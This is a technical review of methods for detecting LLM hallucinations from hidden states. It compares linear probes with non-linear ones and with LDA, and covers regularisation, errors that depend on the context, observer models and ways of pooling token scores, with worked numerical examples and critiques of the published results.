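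The removal test can't rule out a non-linear signal either. In the XOR pattern, true and false cases have identical averages even before anything is removed, yet an MLP probe separates them perfectly. Lee and colleagues also compared how much each group varies along its own main directions, and found almost the same amounts. That comparison can't rule out an XOR pattern either, because its two groups vary equally but along different diagonals.

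Better evidence for the mean shift comes from a pilot experiment with one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one dataset, TruthfulQA. Adding or subtracting multiples of δ from the hidden states at layer 18 while the model was running changed how often it preferred the correct choice. Accuracy differed by 5.8 percentage points between the two ends of the range. Ten random directions had no systematic effect. The logistic regression's weights had only a weak and irregular effect, although they detect hallucinations much better than δ does. So the best direction for detecting an error is not necessarily one that influences the model's answer.

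### Correlated noise and linear discriminant analysis

A probe can gain a lot from numbers whose average is the same in hallucinated and non-hallucinated cases. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first averages 1 higher in hallucinated cases, and the second has the same average in both groups. Within each group, each number has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8.

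The mean shift is (1, 0), so a detector based on it uses only the first number. Its d is 1 and its AUROC is 0.76. If we subtract 0.8 times the second number from the first, the averages stay 1 apart, but much of the shared noise cancels and the standard deviation falls to 0.6. This raises d to 1.67 and the AUROC to 0.88. Removing the mean shift would leave only the second number, which has an AUROC of 0.5 on its own. This example is entirely linear and has the same pattern as the results in the table.

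Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds these weights with the formula

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies within a group and how each pair of numbers varies together. If the two groups are bell-shaped with the same covariance, no classifier of any kind can outperform one that uses these weights.

The difficulty is in estimating Σ. With 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the training part of TruthfulQA contains about 3,300 examples. With so few examples the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the formula cannot even produce an answer. Shrinkage solves this by mixing the estimate with a much simpler matrix:

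Σ_λ = (1 − λ)Σ̂ + λvI

Here Σ̂ is the estimate from the data, v is the average variance and I is the identity matrix, which treats all the numbers as equally noisy and uncorrelated. Setting λ to 1 gives the mean shift, while a small λ keeps the result close to the estimate from the data. In the two-number example, λ = 0.5 halves the correlation to 0.4, so the detector subtracts only 0.4 times the second number and its AUROC is 0.84. This is worse than using the full correlation if 0.8 was right, but it is a useful precaution if 0.8 was estimated from only a few examples.

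With shrinkage, LDA reached 0.920. The mean shift scored 0.834 and regularised logistic regression 0.952, so LDA closes 0.086 of the 0.118 gap between them, or about 73%. Lee and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.032 to groups that are not bell-shaped or to the way regularisation selects features. They conclude that the apparent complexity of the signal is mostly a problem of estimating covariance and not a sign of curvature. The 73% supports the claim about covariance, but it isn't evidence about curvature because all three classifiers are linear.

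Correcting for noise can also make a probe worse. Rescaling the hidden states so that every direction had the same variance lowered logistic regression's score from 0.952 to 0.790, because it magnified directions that contained little except noise.

### Regularisation

Logistic regression learns its weights without estimating Σ, but with this many weights it too can fit accidents of the training examples. Regularisation discourages this by adding a penalty for large weights. The usual version, called L2, minimises

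½|w|² + C × (total training loss)

A small C strengthens the penalty on large weights. Giving a pattern a large weight usually reduces the loss enough to outweigh this penalty if the pattern recurs across thousands of examples, but rarely if it appears by accident in a few. Lee and colleagues found that C = 0.001 worked best, which makes the penalty a thousand times stronger than a common default of C = 1.

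Adding the penalty raised the linear probe's average score from 0.928 to 0.952 in the base models. In the assistant versions of the three models, lowering C from 1 to 0.001 raised it from 0.935 to 0.957. An MLP probe on the same hidden states scored 0.950, which is higher than the linear probe's score with C = 1 but lower than its score with C = 0.001. A new non-linear detector can therefore outperform a poorly regularised linear probe even when the non-linear boundary isn't the reason.

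### Curved boundaries on the same hidden states

The most direct test of linearity is to train a linear probe and an MLP probe on the same hidden states. Lee and colleagues used an MLP with 256 units and dropout. Its AUROC ranged from 0.002 below to 0.001 above that of logistic regression across all nine combinations. The MLP gained nothing even on HaluEval, with 20,000 examples, which weakens the objection that it needed more data to learn a curve. This comparison supports their claim far better than removing the mean shift does.

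The original SAPLMA design, also an MLP, averaged only 0.919 in the same experiments. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the linear boundary, but their own MLP scored 0.952 on the same task. The 0.033 gap between the two MLPs is over ten times the largest difference between the better MLP and the linear probe, so it more likely comes from how each network was built and trained.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* repeats the comparison on assistant models compressed to 4 bits per weight, which run on an ordinary graphics card. Each of the four paired datasets contributed 400 items, with 280 for training and 80 for testing. On TruthfulQA, the linear probes had AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.915 and the MLP probes 0.908 to 0.925. On HaluEval's questions, both types scored at least 0.997. With 80 test items, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.91 is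 about 0.03, three times the largest difference between the probes, so these results are too imprecise to detect a small advantage for either type, though they make a large one unlikely.

Accuracy differed more on one dataset, a synthetic set of statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. The linear probe classified 91 to 96% of the statements correctly and the MLP 98 to 99%, but both had AUROCs of 0.998 or more. The linear probe ranked the statements almost perfectly, so a better threshold would have removed most of the difference.

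Lee and colleagues add two further arguments, both weaker than they look. The first is a control in the style of Hewitt and Liang, in which probes trained on random labels obtained an AUROC of 0.500. Hewitt and Liang gave each word the same random label every time it appeared, so a probe could score well on test data by memorising the labels. Lee and colleagues drew a new label for each example, so no probe could predict the test labels, whatever it had memorised. Their result shows little more than that no test labels leaked into training.

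They also compared logistic regression with twelve more elaborate designs. Eleven of these produced scores, which ranged from 0.680 to 0.890 on the dataset they were trained on. Most of the designs discard the hidden state and keep only a summary, such as 12 numbers describing how its size changes from layer to layer, so their low scores are unsurprising. Another design joined the hidden states of three layers, including the middle one, and scored 0.870, while the middle layer alone scored 0.941. Since the joined input contains everything the middle layer does, the lower score must have come from difficulty in fitting the larger classifier.

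The choice of layer mattered more than the choice between a linear and an MLP probe. Logistic regression averaged 0.918 at the last layer and 0.952 at the best layer for each combination. Averaging the predictions from five well-chosen layers, a method called LayerMix, gave 0.954. The signal is also spread widely within a layer, since a probe using only 100 randomly chosen numbers from it still reached 0.840. Across 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, scores mostly rose with size, from 0.865 to 0.979 on TruthfulQA.

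### From paired data to the model's own answers

Lee and colleagues restrict their conclusions to paired data, and a small experiment of theirs shows why. They had the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B write its own answers to the TruthfulQA questions, producing 447 factual and 370 hallucinated answers. On paired data for this model, the best layer scored 0.943. When they applied the paired mean shift to the model's own answers, the AUROC was 0.477. With groups of this size, guessing typically gives an AUROC within about 0.02 of 0.5, so the direction was uninformative for these answers.

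They also calculated the mean shift for the model's own answers and compared the two directions. Their cosine was −0.095, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. An average over a few hundred answers is a noisy estimate in thousands of dimensions, and noise pulls the cosine towards zero, so the true cosine may be somewhat further from zero. Noise alone seems unlikely to explain why the transfer failed.

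In this one pilot, a direction learned from one kind of answer failed on another kind. The signal in a model's own answers may still be linear, because a probe trained on those answers can find a different direction. For example, the linear probes that Orgad and colleagues trained on Mistral's own trivia answers reached 0.85.

Similarly, the average cosine between the paired datasets' mean shifts was 0.116, compared with 0.849 between two halves of TruthfulQA that contained different categories of question. Lee and colleagues suggest that different types of hallucination have different directions. The comparison can't establish this, because the two halves also share a format and a way of producing false answers, which could explain the high cosine between them. For Mistral, probes moved from one dataset to another averaged 0.703 even after adjustment on 500 examples from the new dataset,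 compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

In these results, "linear" therefore means only that a flat boundary does as well as a curved one on each dataset. The boundary itself differs between datasets. Directions at right angles can be added without cancelling, so one linear probe trained on several datasets might still work on all of them.

### Scoring every token

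The main evidence against linear probes comes from long answers, in which the probe has to score each token. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, argue that linear probes miss non-linear structure. They trained a linear and a non-linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with labels for invented names, dates, citations and similar details. They report a higher AUROC for the non-linear probe on LongFact, a set of requests for detailed factual text (0.953 against 0.902), and on the trivia questions in TriviaQA (0.922 against 0.834). The linear probe scored higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations (0.965 against 0.955).

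These AUROCs are doubtful because the paper reports the same numbers as accuracies in all eight cases, so at least one of the two columns must be wrong. The precision and recall that Liang and Wang also report suggest that the numbers are accuracies. If they are, both probes' results on HealthBench imply that 2.9% of the tokens are hallucinated, an agreement that would be a strange coincidence if the numbers were AUROCs. But a detector that never flagged anything would then have an accuracy of 0.971 on HealthBench, higher than either probe's.

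The paper contains one other comparison that does not depend on this column, the share of hallucinated tokens each probe catches when the threshold wrongly flags 10% of other tokens. The MLP probe caught more on all four test sets. The gain was between 1 and 4 percentage points on three of them, while on TriviaQA the share rose from 17% to 69%. The TriviaQA answers came from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, so that result may reflect robustness to new material more than the shape of the boundary.

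It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from training. Liang and Wang trained their MLP with a four-part loss. One part, the focal loss, gives more weight to tokens the probe classifies poorly. Without it, the reported AUROC fell by 0.372, over seven times the MLP's lead on LongFact. A linear probe can use the same loss, but the paper never isolates the MLP's effect by training both probes in exactly the same way. Liang and Wang also mention small trainable additions to the language model, although they describe that model as frozen. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results to the difference between whole paired answers and single tokens. That may be right, but the token-level evidence for a curved boundary is so confounded that the disagreement needs little explanation.

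### Features from several layers

Other detectors use a non-linear classifier on a different input. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the change that each layer makes to a token's hidden state. It measures how far this change points towards the hidden states of the other tokens and converts the results into shares that add up to one. It then compares these with the shares of attention that the layer gives to the same tokens, using only the 20 tokens with the most attention. The change probably came from attention if the two sets of shares are similar, and from the layer's feed-forward network, which adds knowledge stored in the model, if they differ.

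Averaging this over the tokens gives one number per layer. The probe therefore takes a few dozen numbers as input instead of several thousand, and passes them through an MLP with fewer than 16,000 weights. Across three models and four question sets, it scored between 0.73 and 0.84. It scored higher than SAPLMA in ten of the twelve combinations, but lower on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 (0.768 versus 0.823) and with Llama-3 (0.733 versus 0.765).

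The different input can explain these wins, but a curved boundary cannot, since SAPLMA is also an MLP. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention shares with equal ones, the score for Gemma-2 on HaluEval fell from 0.844 to 0.799. Leaving out the middle layers lowered it to 0.777.

A simple network did badly on these compressed features, though. The probe scored 0.641 on TriviaQA with one hidden layer, 0.740 with two, 0.789 with three and 0.800 with four. A network with one hidden layer can already draw a curved boundary, so part of the improvement from adding layers may come from easier training. The result is compatible with the success of linear probes elsewhere, because reducing the language model's hidden states to one number per layer removes most of the dimensions that make a flat boundary flexible.

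The same applies to GHOST, which *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a non-linear classifier of truthfulness. It combines measurements of how the hidden states change across layers with the model's output probabilities. Its main target is hallucinations with unstable internal reasoning, but it also targets "stubborn" ones, where the layers settle on an answer too early. If both instability and settling too early are signs of error, correct answers lie in the middle of a scale of stability, and no single threshold can separate them from the errors. A non-linear boundary would help with such a feature, but so would splitting it into two features for a linear probe. GHOST outperformed other detectors that use internal states on four benchmarks, but Mao and colleagues changed the input and the classifier together, so we can't tell from that result alone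 which change was responsible.

Extra input can make a detector more accurate even when the kind of classifier stays the same. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a detector that beats earlier methods in most settings when given only the question, and is more accurate when given the answer too.

### A linear probe on an adapted model

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked language models for long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet check the names, dates, citations and other details by web search. They then trained two detectors, an ordinary linear probe and the same probe combined with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the language model's layers, so training changes the hidden states as well as the probe.

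| Test set and model | Linear probe | Linear probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.948 | 0.983 |

The final decision boundary is linear in both columns, so the improvement of 0.03 to 0.05 comes from the hidden states. The ordinary probe was evidently not using all the information available from the model. In this sense a plain linear probe is not enough, but the improvement did not come from using an MLP.

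The adapted layers could have helped in at least two ways. They may perform non-linear computation that the original model did not, in which case LoRA acts as a very large non-linear probe. Or they may move existing information to the layer where the probe is attached. Obeso and colleagues placed the probe 95% of the way through the network (layer 30 of 32 in the smaller model). In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, late layers did clearly worse than middle ones, by about as much as LoRA improves results here. Testing a linear probe at a middle layer, or one that combines several layers, would help decide between the two explanations.

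Changing the model could also change what it writes. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original output probabilities. With a moderate penalty, the output stayed almost the same and the AUROC on LongFact was still 0.890 for the smaller model. So most of the gain does not depend on making the model answer differently.

Neither detector is reliable enough to use without supervision. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the correct details in LongFact, the linear probes caught 59% of the hallucinated details in the smaller model and 65% in the larger. The LoRA probes caught 68% and 72%. Some of the remaining error comes from mistakes in the labels, which would lower even a perfect detector's measured score. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, their labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16%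 of the unaltered details as errors.

They also varied the training data while keeping the linear probe the same. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and adding more trivia examples did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. On long answers, training a linear probe on the right data therefore improved its score more than using LoRA did.

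## Errors that depend on the context

Whether an answer is a contextual hallucination depends on both the answer and its source. "The museum opens at 8" is faithful if the leaflet pasted into the prompt gives 8 as the opening time, and a hallucination if the leaflet gives 9. Formally, the label y(a, s) of an answer a with source s depends on the context if y(a, s₁) ≠ y(a, s₂) for two different sources s₁ and s₂.

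In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) deliberately created errors that depend on the context. One reply in their data calls Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century. The source originally called him one of the century's most significant cultural icons. They changed it to call him one of the century's least well-known musicians, which made the unchanged reply an error. When there is no source document, whether an answer is correct still depends on the question. "Vienna" is correct if the question asks for the capital of Austria, but not if it asks for the capital of Australia.

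A linear probe can do as well as an MLP probe on a whole dataset without comparing answers with their context, for example if the hallucinated answers contain more names and numbers. Errors that depend on the context therefore need separate tests.

### Why separate features are not enough

Let s be +1 if the leaflet gives 8 and −1 if it gives 9, and let a be +1 if the answer is 8 and −1 if the answer is 9.

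| Leaflet | Answer | s | a | a × s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | supported |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | −1 | −1 | hallucinated |
| 9 | 8 | −1 | 1 | −1 | hallucinated |
| 9 | 9 | −1 | −1 | 1 | supported |

This is the XOR pattern again, so no weighted sum of a and s separates the labels. More elaborate features don't help if the detector computes them separately for the answer and the source and then adds them. Such a detector's score is f(a) + g(s), where f and g can be any functions, including large neural networks. The two supported pairs have a total score of f(8) + g(8) + f(9) + g(9), and the two hallucinated pairs have the same total. If one supported pair scores above both hallucinated pairs, the other must score below both. The AUROC is therefore always 0.5.

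The product a × s is 1 for both supported pairs and −1 for both hallucinated ones, so a linear probe that gets this product as an input can separate them without any other feature. If there are more than two possible opening hours, the answer and the source can each be represented by a list of numbers, with a 1 in the position for the stated hour and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products at each position, is 1 if the hours match and 0 otherwise.

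Real contradictions often involve different words, such as "bald" in the source and "haircut" in the answer, so a general detector would need the product of every source feature with every answer feature. Two hidden states of 4,096 numbers each have about 16.8 million such products. A few thousand labelled examples are far too few to learn a weight for each product without strong regularisation.

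### What attention may already have computed

The language model may do this multiplication itself. In an attention module, it computes one vector from the current token and another from each earlier token, and the dot product of the two determines how much information the current token takes from the earlier one. Attention therefore multiplies features of the answer by features of the source at every layer. The small network that follows can turn the result into a number that a linear probe can read, as happens with negation. Because tokens receive information only from earlier tokens, this works only if the source comes before the answer and the probe reads the answer's tokens.

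Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether linear probes respond to a match between a statement and its context. They gave Llama 2 7B a premise, such as a picture caption about four children playing in water, and then a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet." A logistic regression probe trained on examples with premises gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.90 when the premise implied them and 0.10 when it contradicted them. A probe trained without premises gave averages of 0.67 and 0.31, so the direction it learned from isolated sentences also captures some of the relation between a hypothesis and its premise.

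These averages overstate the effect, because the wording of a hypothesis in this dataset partly reveals its label. One probe that showed no sensitivity to premises still classified 63% of the hypotheses correctly. The probes also reacted to premises that should have made no difference. For probes trained without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters typically changed the probability about as much as the relevant premise did. For the logistic regression probes that classified best, training with premises reduced the change from these irrelevant premises to between half and three quarters of the change from the relevant one.

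When the prompt called the caption incorrect instead of correct, the averages only moved from 0.90 to 0.81 and from 0.10 to 0.19. The same change had a much larger effect on school science questions, where the averages moved from 0.92 to 0.60 and from 0.10 to 0.40. On the captions, then, the probe mostly detected whether the two sentences fit together, not whether the prompt as a whole supported the second one.

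Schouten and colleagues also pushed the hidden states of true-labelled premises in Llama 2 13B towards "false" along the truth direction. This lowered the probability of hypotheses that followed from those premises by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of hypotheses that the premises contradicted. So the model seems to use a premise's position along this direction when it computes the position of a later sentence.

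### Directions that move with the context

A fixed linear probe also depends on the truth direction staying the same when the context changes. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how much it changes in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they told the model to support it in one prompt and refute it in another, with and without a relevant text, and recorded the hidden state just before the reply. They subtracted the state for the false reply from the state for the true reply to get a vector, then measured the angle between the vectors with and without the text, and the ratio of their squared lengths.

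In early layers, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. The angle between them was smallest around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and in later layers in the two smaller models, but it never reached zero. This matters for a probe because a vector that turns by 60 degrees keeps only half its length along the old direction. Texts that contradicted what the models had learned in training turned the vector further than texts that agreed with it. In Llama's last layer, adding a text also made the vector significantly longer on seven of eight datasets.

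It is less clear that these vectors represent truth. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses both of its vectors but leaves the angle and the ratio unchanged. The measurements therefore describe how a text changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, and would be the same if every label were wrong. However, Adarsh and colleagues also trained separate probes on the truth labels, and these often worked best in the middle layers too.

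In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B to general yes-no questions, then replayed a conversation in which a model describes the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end, false answers to questions about the conversation's topic scored as more factual than true ones, while general questions kept roughly their original scores. A probe could therefore pass a check on general knowledge and still fail on the subject the user is discussing.

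### Probes for summaries, replies and descriptions

CH-Wang and colleagues tested probes on longer answers. They had Llama 2 13B summarise news articles, reply in conversations using a supplied fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the smallest pieces of text that would have to change to make each answer faithful. Separate linear probes for each of the model's attention modules and feed-forward networks then scored every token.

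They also built a probe with attention pooling, which combines the hidden states of several tokens before scoring them:

p = σ(w·h̄), where h̄ = Σ αⱼhⱼ and αⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σ exp(q·hₖ)

Here hⱼ is the hidden state of token j, and training sets both w and q. The weights αⱼ add up to one, and tokens with a high q·hⱼ get most of the weight. Suppose three tokens have individual scores w·hⱼ of −1, −1 and 2, and q·hⱼ values of 0, 0 and 3. Their weights are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the pooled score is about 1.7, compared with 0 for a plain average.

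Attention pooling doesn't compare the answer with the source, even though it is non-linear. The vector q is the same for every text, and the sum includes only tokens of the answer. Pooling can therefore detect a mismatch with the source only if the language model has already represented it in the hidden states of those tokens. The best single-layer pooling probe scored at most 0.02 higher than the best single-layer linear probe at locating hallucinated text, probably because each hidden state already contains information from earlier tokens. Pooling can also make a detector more dependent on its training data. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025), attention pooling was slightly better than the paper's own method on new questions from the training dataset but clearly worse on a different dataset.

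For whole answers, CH-Wang and colleagues combined pooling probes from all the layers and reported F1, which balances precision against recall, the share of hallucinations that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers trained and tested the probes on natural errors, which Llama made itself, and on synthetic ones. For the synthetic news errors, people had edited the summaries. For the other two tasks, the researchers kept a human-written answer and altered the source.

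| Training errors | Test errors | News | Conversations | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic | Natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Natural | Synthetic | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

F1 depends on the base rate, so a useful baseline is a detector that flags every answer. It would score 0.44, 0.82 and 0.70 on the natural errors of the three tasks, and 0.67 on the synthetic errors of each. For conversations and restaurants, probes trained on synthetic errors were hardly better than this baseline on natural ones. They may have learned to recognise an altered source, which would not help with natural errors because their sources are intact.

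The results in the opposite direction, from natural to synthetic errors, are the best evidence in this experiment that the hidden states encode whether an answer matches its source. Probes trained on natural errors had never seen an altered source, so they could not have learned to recognise one. The supported and hallucinated answers in the synthetic test data came from the same pool of human-written text, so the probes could not tell them apart from the answer alone. They still scored 0.90 on conversations and 0.94 on restaurants. The restaurant score is a little less convincing because many of the alterations removed attributes. A short list of attributes may also lead Llama to invent details, so the probes may have learned to associate short lists with hallucination. This explanation doesn't apply to the conversations.

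The score of 0.17 on news may be largely due to the threshold, though it looks like a complete failure. A detector that flagged half the summaries at random would score 0.5, so this probe must have flagged very few. The same is probably true of a probe that was trained on news and scored 0.06 on restaurant descriptions.

At every layer, the probes had more trouble detecting contradictions of the source than unsupported additions. This would be expected if they partly detect whether the source contains similar material, because an added detail is often new, while a contradiction can reuse the source's words. The probes also reached 95% of their best performance by layer 4 of 40, which is early for comparing meaning but not for detecting that a word is new.

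### A second model as reader

A probe can detect errors in an answer using hidden states from a model that didn't write it. When CH-Wang and colleagues fed the same answers to the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, probes on the two models detected the errors about equally well. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) built a detector that works this way. They give an observer model, usually a version of Google's Gemma 2, a source followed by a text that another model wrote, and apply a linear probe to the observer's hidden state at the final full stop.

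The probe on the 9B observer reached an F1 of 0.98 on news summaries in which GPT-4.1-mini had written either a faithful sentence or one with an invented detail. O'Neill and colleagues also made ContraTales, a set of short stories that open with a fact, continue with several neutral sentences and end with a sentence that fits the fact or contradicts it. In one story, Jack has been bald for ten years, and at the end he goes to the barber for either scalp oil, which fits, or a haircut, which doesn't. On these stories, probes on the best layers reached an F1 of 0.70 with the 9B observer and 0.84 with the 27B observer.

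They compared the probe with simpler detectors:

- Lexical overlap measures how many of the answer's words and short phrases are absent from the source.
- Entity verification does the same for names.
- Semantic similarity compares the final sentence with the most similar sentence in the source.
- Lookback Lens measures how much attention the model pays to the source compared with the text that follows it.

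On news, Lookback Lens scored within 5 to 8 points of the probe, and word overlap within about 15. On ContraTales, the probe scored 0.75 in this comparison, while word overlap scored 0.66, entity verification 0.55 and Lookback Lens 0.48. If half the endings are contradictions, flagging every ending would score 0.67, so word overlap is no better than that and the 9B probe is only modestly better.

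None of these baselines tests the ending alone, and the paper's examples suggest that one should. The contradictory endings are ordinary events, such as Jack getting a haircut, Sarah eating the sandwich her friend offers, and Daniel swimming laps before a race. The endings that fit are often more unusual, like going to a barber for scalp oil or refusing the sandwich. A classifier could learn this difference without using the start of the story. The same concern applies to the improvement from 0.75 to 0.89 after O'Neill and colleagues trained the 9B observer further on correct stories, because that training also exposed it to what correct endings tend to look like.

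A different weakness of the news result is that the probe's direction seems to separate copied from new material at least as much as supported from unsupported material. When O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe on a million passages of ordinary text, the passages that scored as least hallucinated were consistently repetitive. When they steered Gemma 2 2B strongly one way along this direction as it wrote summaries, the hallucination rate rose to 86% and repetition nearly disappeared. Steering it strongly the other way lowered the hallucination rate to 35% but made 84% of the output repetitive. Copying is a good sign that a news summary is faithful, but it doesn't help detect errors that depend on context, such as saying that a bald man needs a haircut.

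### Grounding Probes

*Grounding Probes* also uses an observer, but with human labels and naturally occurring errors from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that six language models wrote from supplied texts. The observer reads the source, question and finished answer in a single pass, without generating text. The method averages the answer's hidden states at a layer just past the middle of the network, rescales each number to a common spread and reduces the result to its 512 main directions of variation. A logistic regression then turns these 512 numbers into a probability. The steps after the averaging combine into one weighted sum, so the detector is an ordinary linear probe.

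The reduction to 512 numbers is meant to prevent overfitting. With the largest observer, Qwen2.5 14B, a probe on all 5,120 numbers had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data and 0.801 on new answers. The reduction raised the AUROC on new answers to 0.894, and choosing a suitable regularisation strength instead raised it slightly more. With the smaller observers, the reduced probes scored between 0.879 and 0.888.

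The four observer models did much worse when asked directly whether any part of the answer lacked support, with AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.73. The test used a single untuned prompt, so better prompts might narrow the gap. Still, the result suggests that the hidden states encode the comparison linearly and that the models don't fully use this information when giving their own verdicts.

RAGTruth pairs each source with answers from all six models, so a probe can't tell from the source alone which answers are wrong. In the conversation data, the answers stayed fixed and the sources changed instead. A probe on RAGTruth could therefore rely on features of the answer, such as its length. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664, but the best probe still scored 0.881 among answers of similar length. Other features of the answer could also matter, and a test that also paired each answer with a second source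 would show how much. The paper includes no non-linear probe, so its results don't show whether one would do better.

### Separating the answer from the question

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, put the multiplication into the detector itself. Their method, QAOD (Question-Answer Orthogonal Decomposition), takes the hidden state at the last token of the question, h_Q, and at the last token of the answer, h_A. It then removes from the answer's state the part that points in the same direction as the question's:

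v = h_A − (h_A·h_Q / |h_Q|²) h_Q

The dot product h_A·h_Q multiplies features of the answer by features of the question, which is necessary for detecting whether they match. Suppose the question's state is (s, 1), with s = 1 for Austria and −1 for Australia, and the answer's state is (a, 1), with a = 1 for Vienna and −1 for Canberra. For Austria and Vienna, the dot product and |h_Q|² are both 2, so v = (1, 1) − (1, 1) = (0, 0). For Australia and Vienna, the dot product is 0, so nothing is removed and v = (1, 1). Across all four pairs, the second number in v is 0 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones. A linear probe could therefore detect the match from v, which it couldn't do from the original numbers.

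In real hidden states, the dot product mixes thousands of features, most of them unrelated to correctness, so QAOD selects its inputs. It scores each layer by the distance between the average true and average hallucinated cases, relative to the spread within each group, and chooses 15 layers, penalising those that resemble layers already chosen. From each chosen layer, it keeps the numbers that account for 90% of the total score. An MLP probe then classifies the result, using either v alone or v with selected features of the question.

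The version with question features had the highest AUROC on all 16 combinations of model and dataset, with 0.90 to 0.92 on TriviaQA against 0.83 to 0.87 for SAPLMA. But question features can help without any comparison, because some questions are simply harder. Yao and colleagues measured this when they trained detectors on three general question sets and tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions:

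| Input to the MLP | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.724 |
| Question only | 0.711 | 0.730 |
| Question and answer | 0.699 | 0.761 |
| Answer with the question's direction removed | 0.767 | 0.775 |

The question alone scored higher than the answer alone, although it contains nothing about the model's answer. An MLP given both can in principle learn the products it needs, and it came within 0.014 of QAOD for the larger model. The gap was 0.068 for the smaller model, so QAOD's built-in multiplication, or the removal of subject matter that comes with it, helped considerably there.

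QAOD's margin over SAPLMA on BioASQ depends on the training run. For the larger model, QAOD scored 0.775 and SAPLMA 0.636 in the main comparison, but their averages over five runs were 0.768 and 0.724. For the smaller model, the margin stayed large, at 0.777 against 0.514. Yao and colleagues always used an MLP, so it is unknown whether a linear probe on v would do as well.

### What averaging over a long answer loses

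Averaging hidden states before applying a linear probe gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. One wrong detail therefore affects the result less as the answer gets longer. Suppose the four tokens of a wrong date each score 5, all other tokens score −1, and the detector flags any answer with an average above zero. In an answer of 20 tokens, the average is 0.2, so the detector flags it. In an answer of 200 tokens with the same wrong date, the average is −0.88, so the detector doesn't flag it.

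Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution, since the highest score is 5 in both answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) uses a related method. A small network computes a set of features for each token, and the detector keeps the highest value of each feature across the answer, so different features can come from different tokens. A linear layer then scores the result. Fujikawa and Sato prove that if only s of an answer's T tokens are informative and the rest contribute exactly nothing, the squared size of the training signal is larger than with averaging by a factor that grows like (T/s)². In practice, the other tokens contribute some noise, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why averaging can fail than for predicting how badly it will.

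The noise especially affects the highest score, because a longer answer has more chances of a false alarm. If each correct token independently has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, a correct answer triggers a false alarm 18% of the time if it has 20 tokens and 87% of the time if it has 200. *HALT* (2026), which describes a detector that uses output probabilities instead of hidden states, found that averaging only the top 15% of steps beat averaging all of them by 1.8 points and using the single highest by 2.4.

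A full average can still work better than a badly chosen single token. In *Grounding Probes*, when each method used its best layer, the average beat the answer's second-last token by at least 0.10 AUROC for every observer. But neither an average nor a single final token can show a user which of an answer's forty details is wrong.

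## Errors the model does not represent as errors

A language model that has learned something false from its training text may state it exactly as it states a fact. Its hidden state may then contain no sign of the error, in which case neither a curved decision boundary nor more training examples would help a probe detect it.

Suppose a model's only source on an obscure company gives the founding year as 1921. The model learns that year and gives it when asked. Its hidden states depend only on its training and the prompt, so they are the same whether the company was founded in 1921 or 1912. Any classifier that reads only those states scores the answer the same in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

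Usually only some of a model's errors are like this, which limits a detector without making it useless. Let D be the largest gap that any detector can achieve between the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it flags. A detector that flags a share x of the right answers then catches at most x + D of the wrong ones, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over all values of x gives

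AUROC ≤ ½ + D − D²/2

If D is 0, no detector can achieve an AUROC above 0.5 on new answers. If D is 0.2, the highest AUROC any classifier can reach is 0.68.

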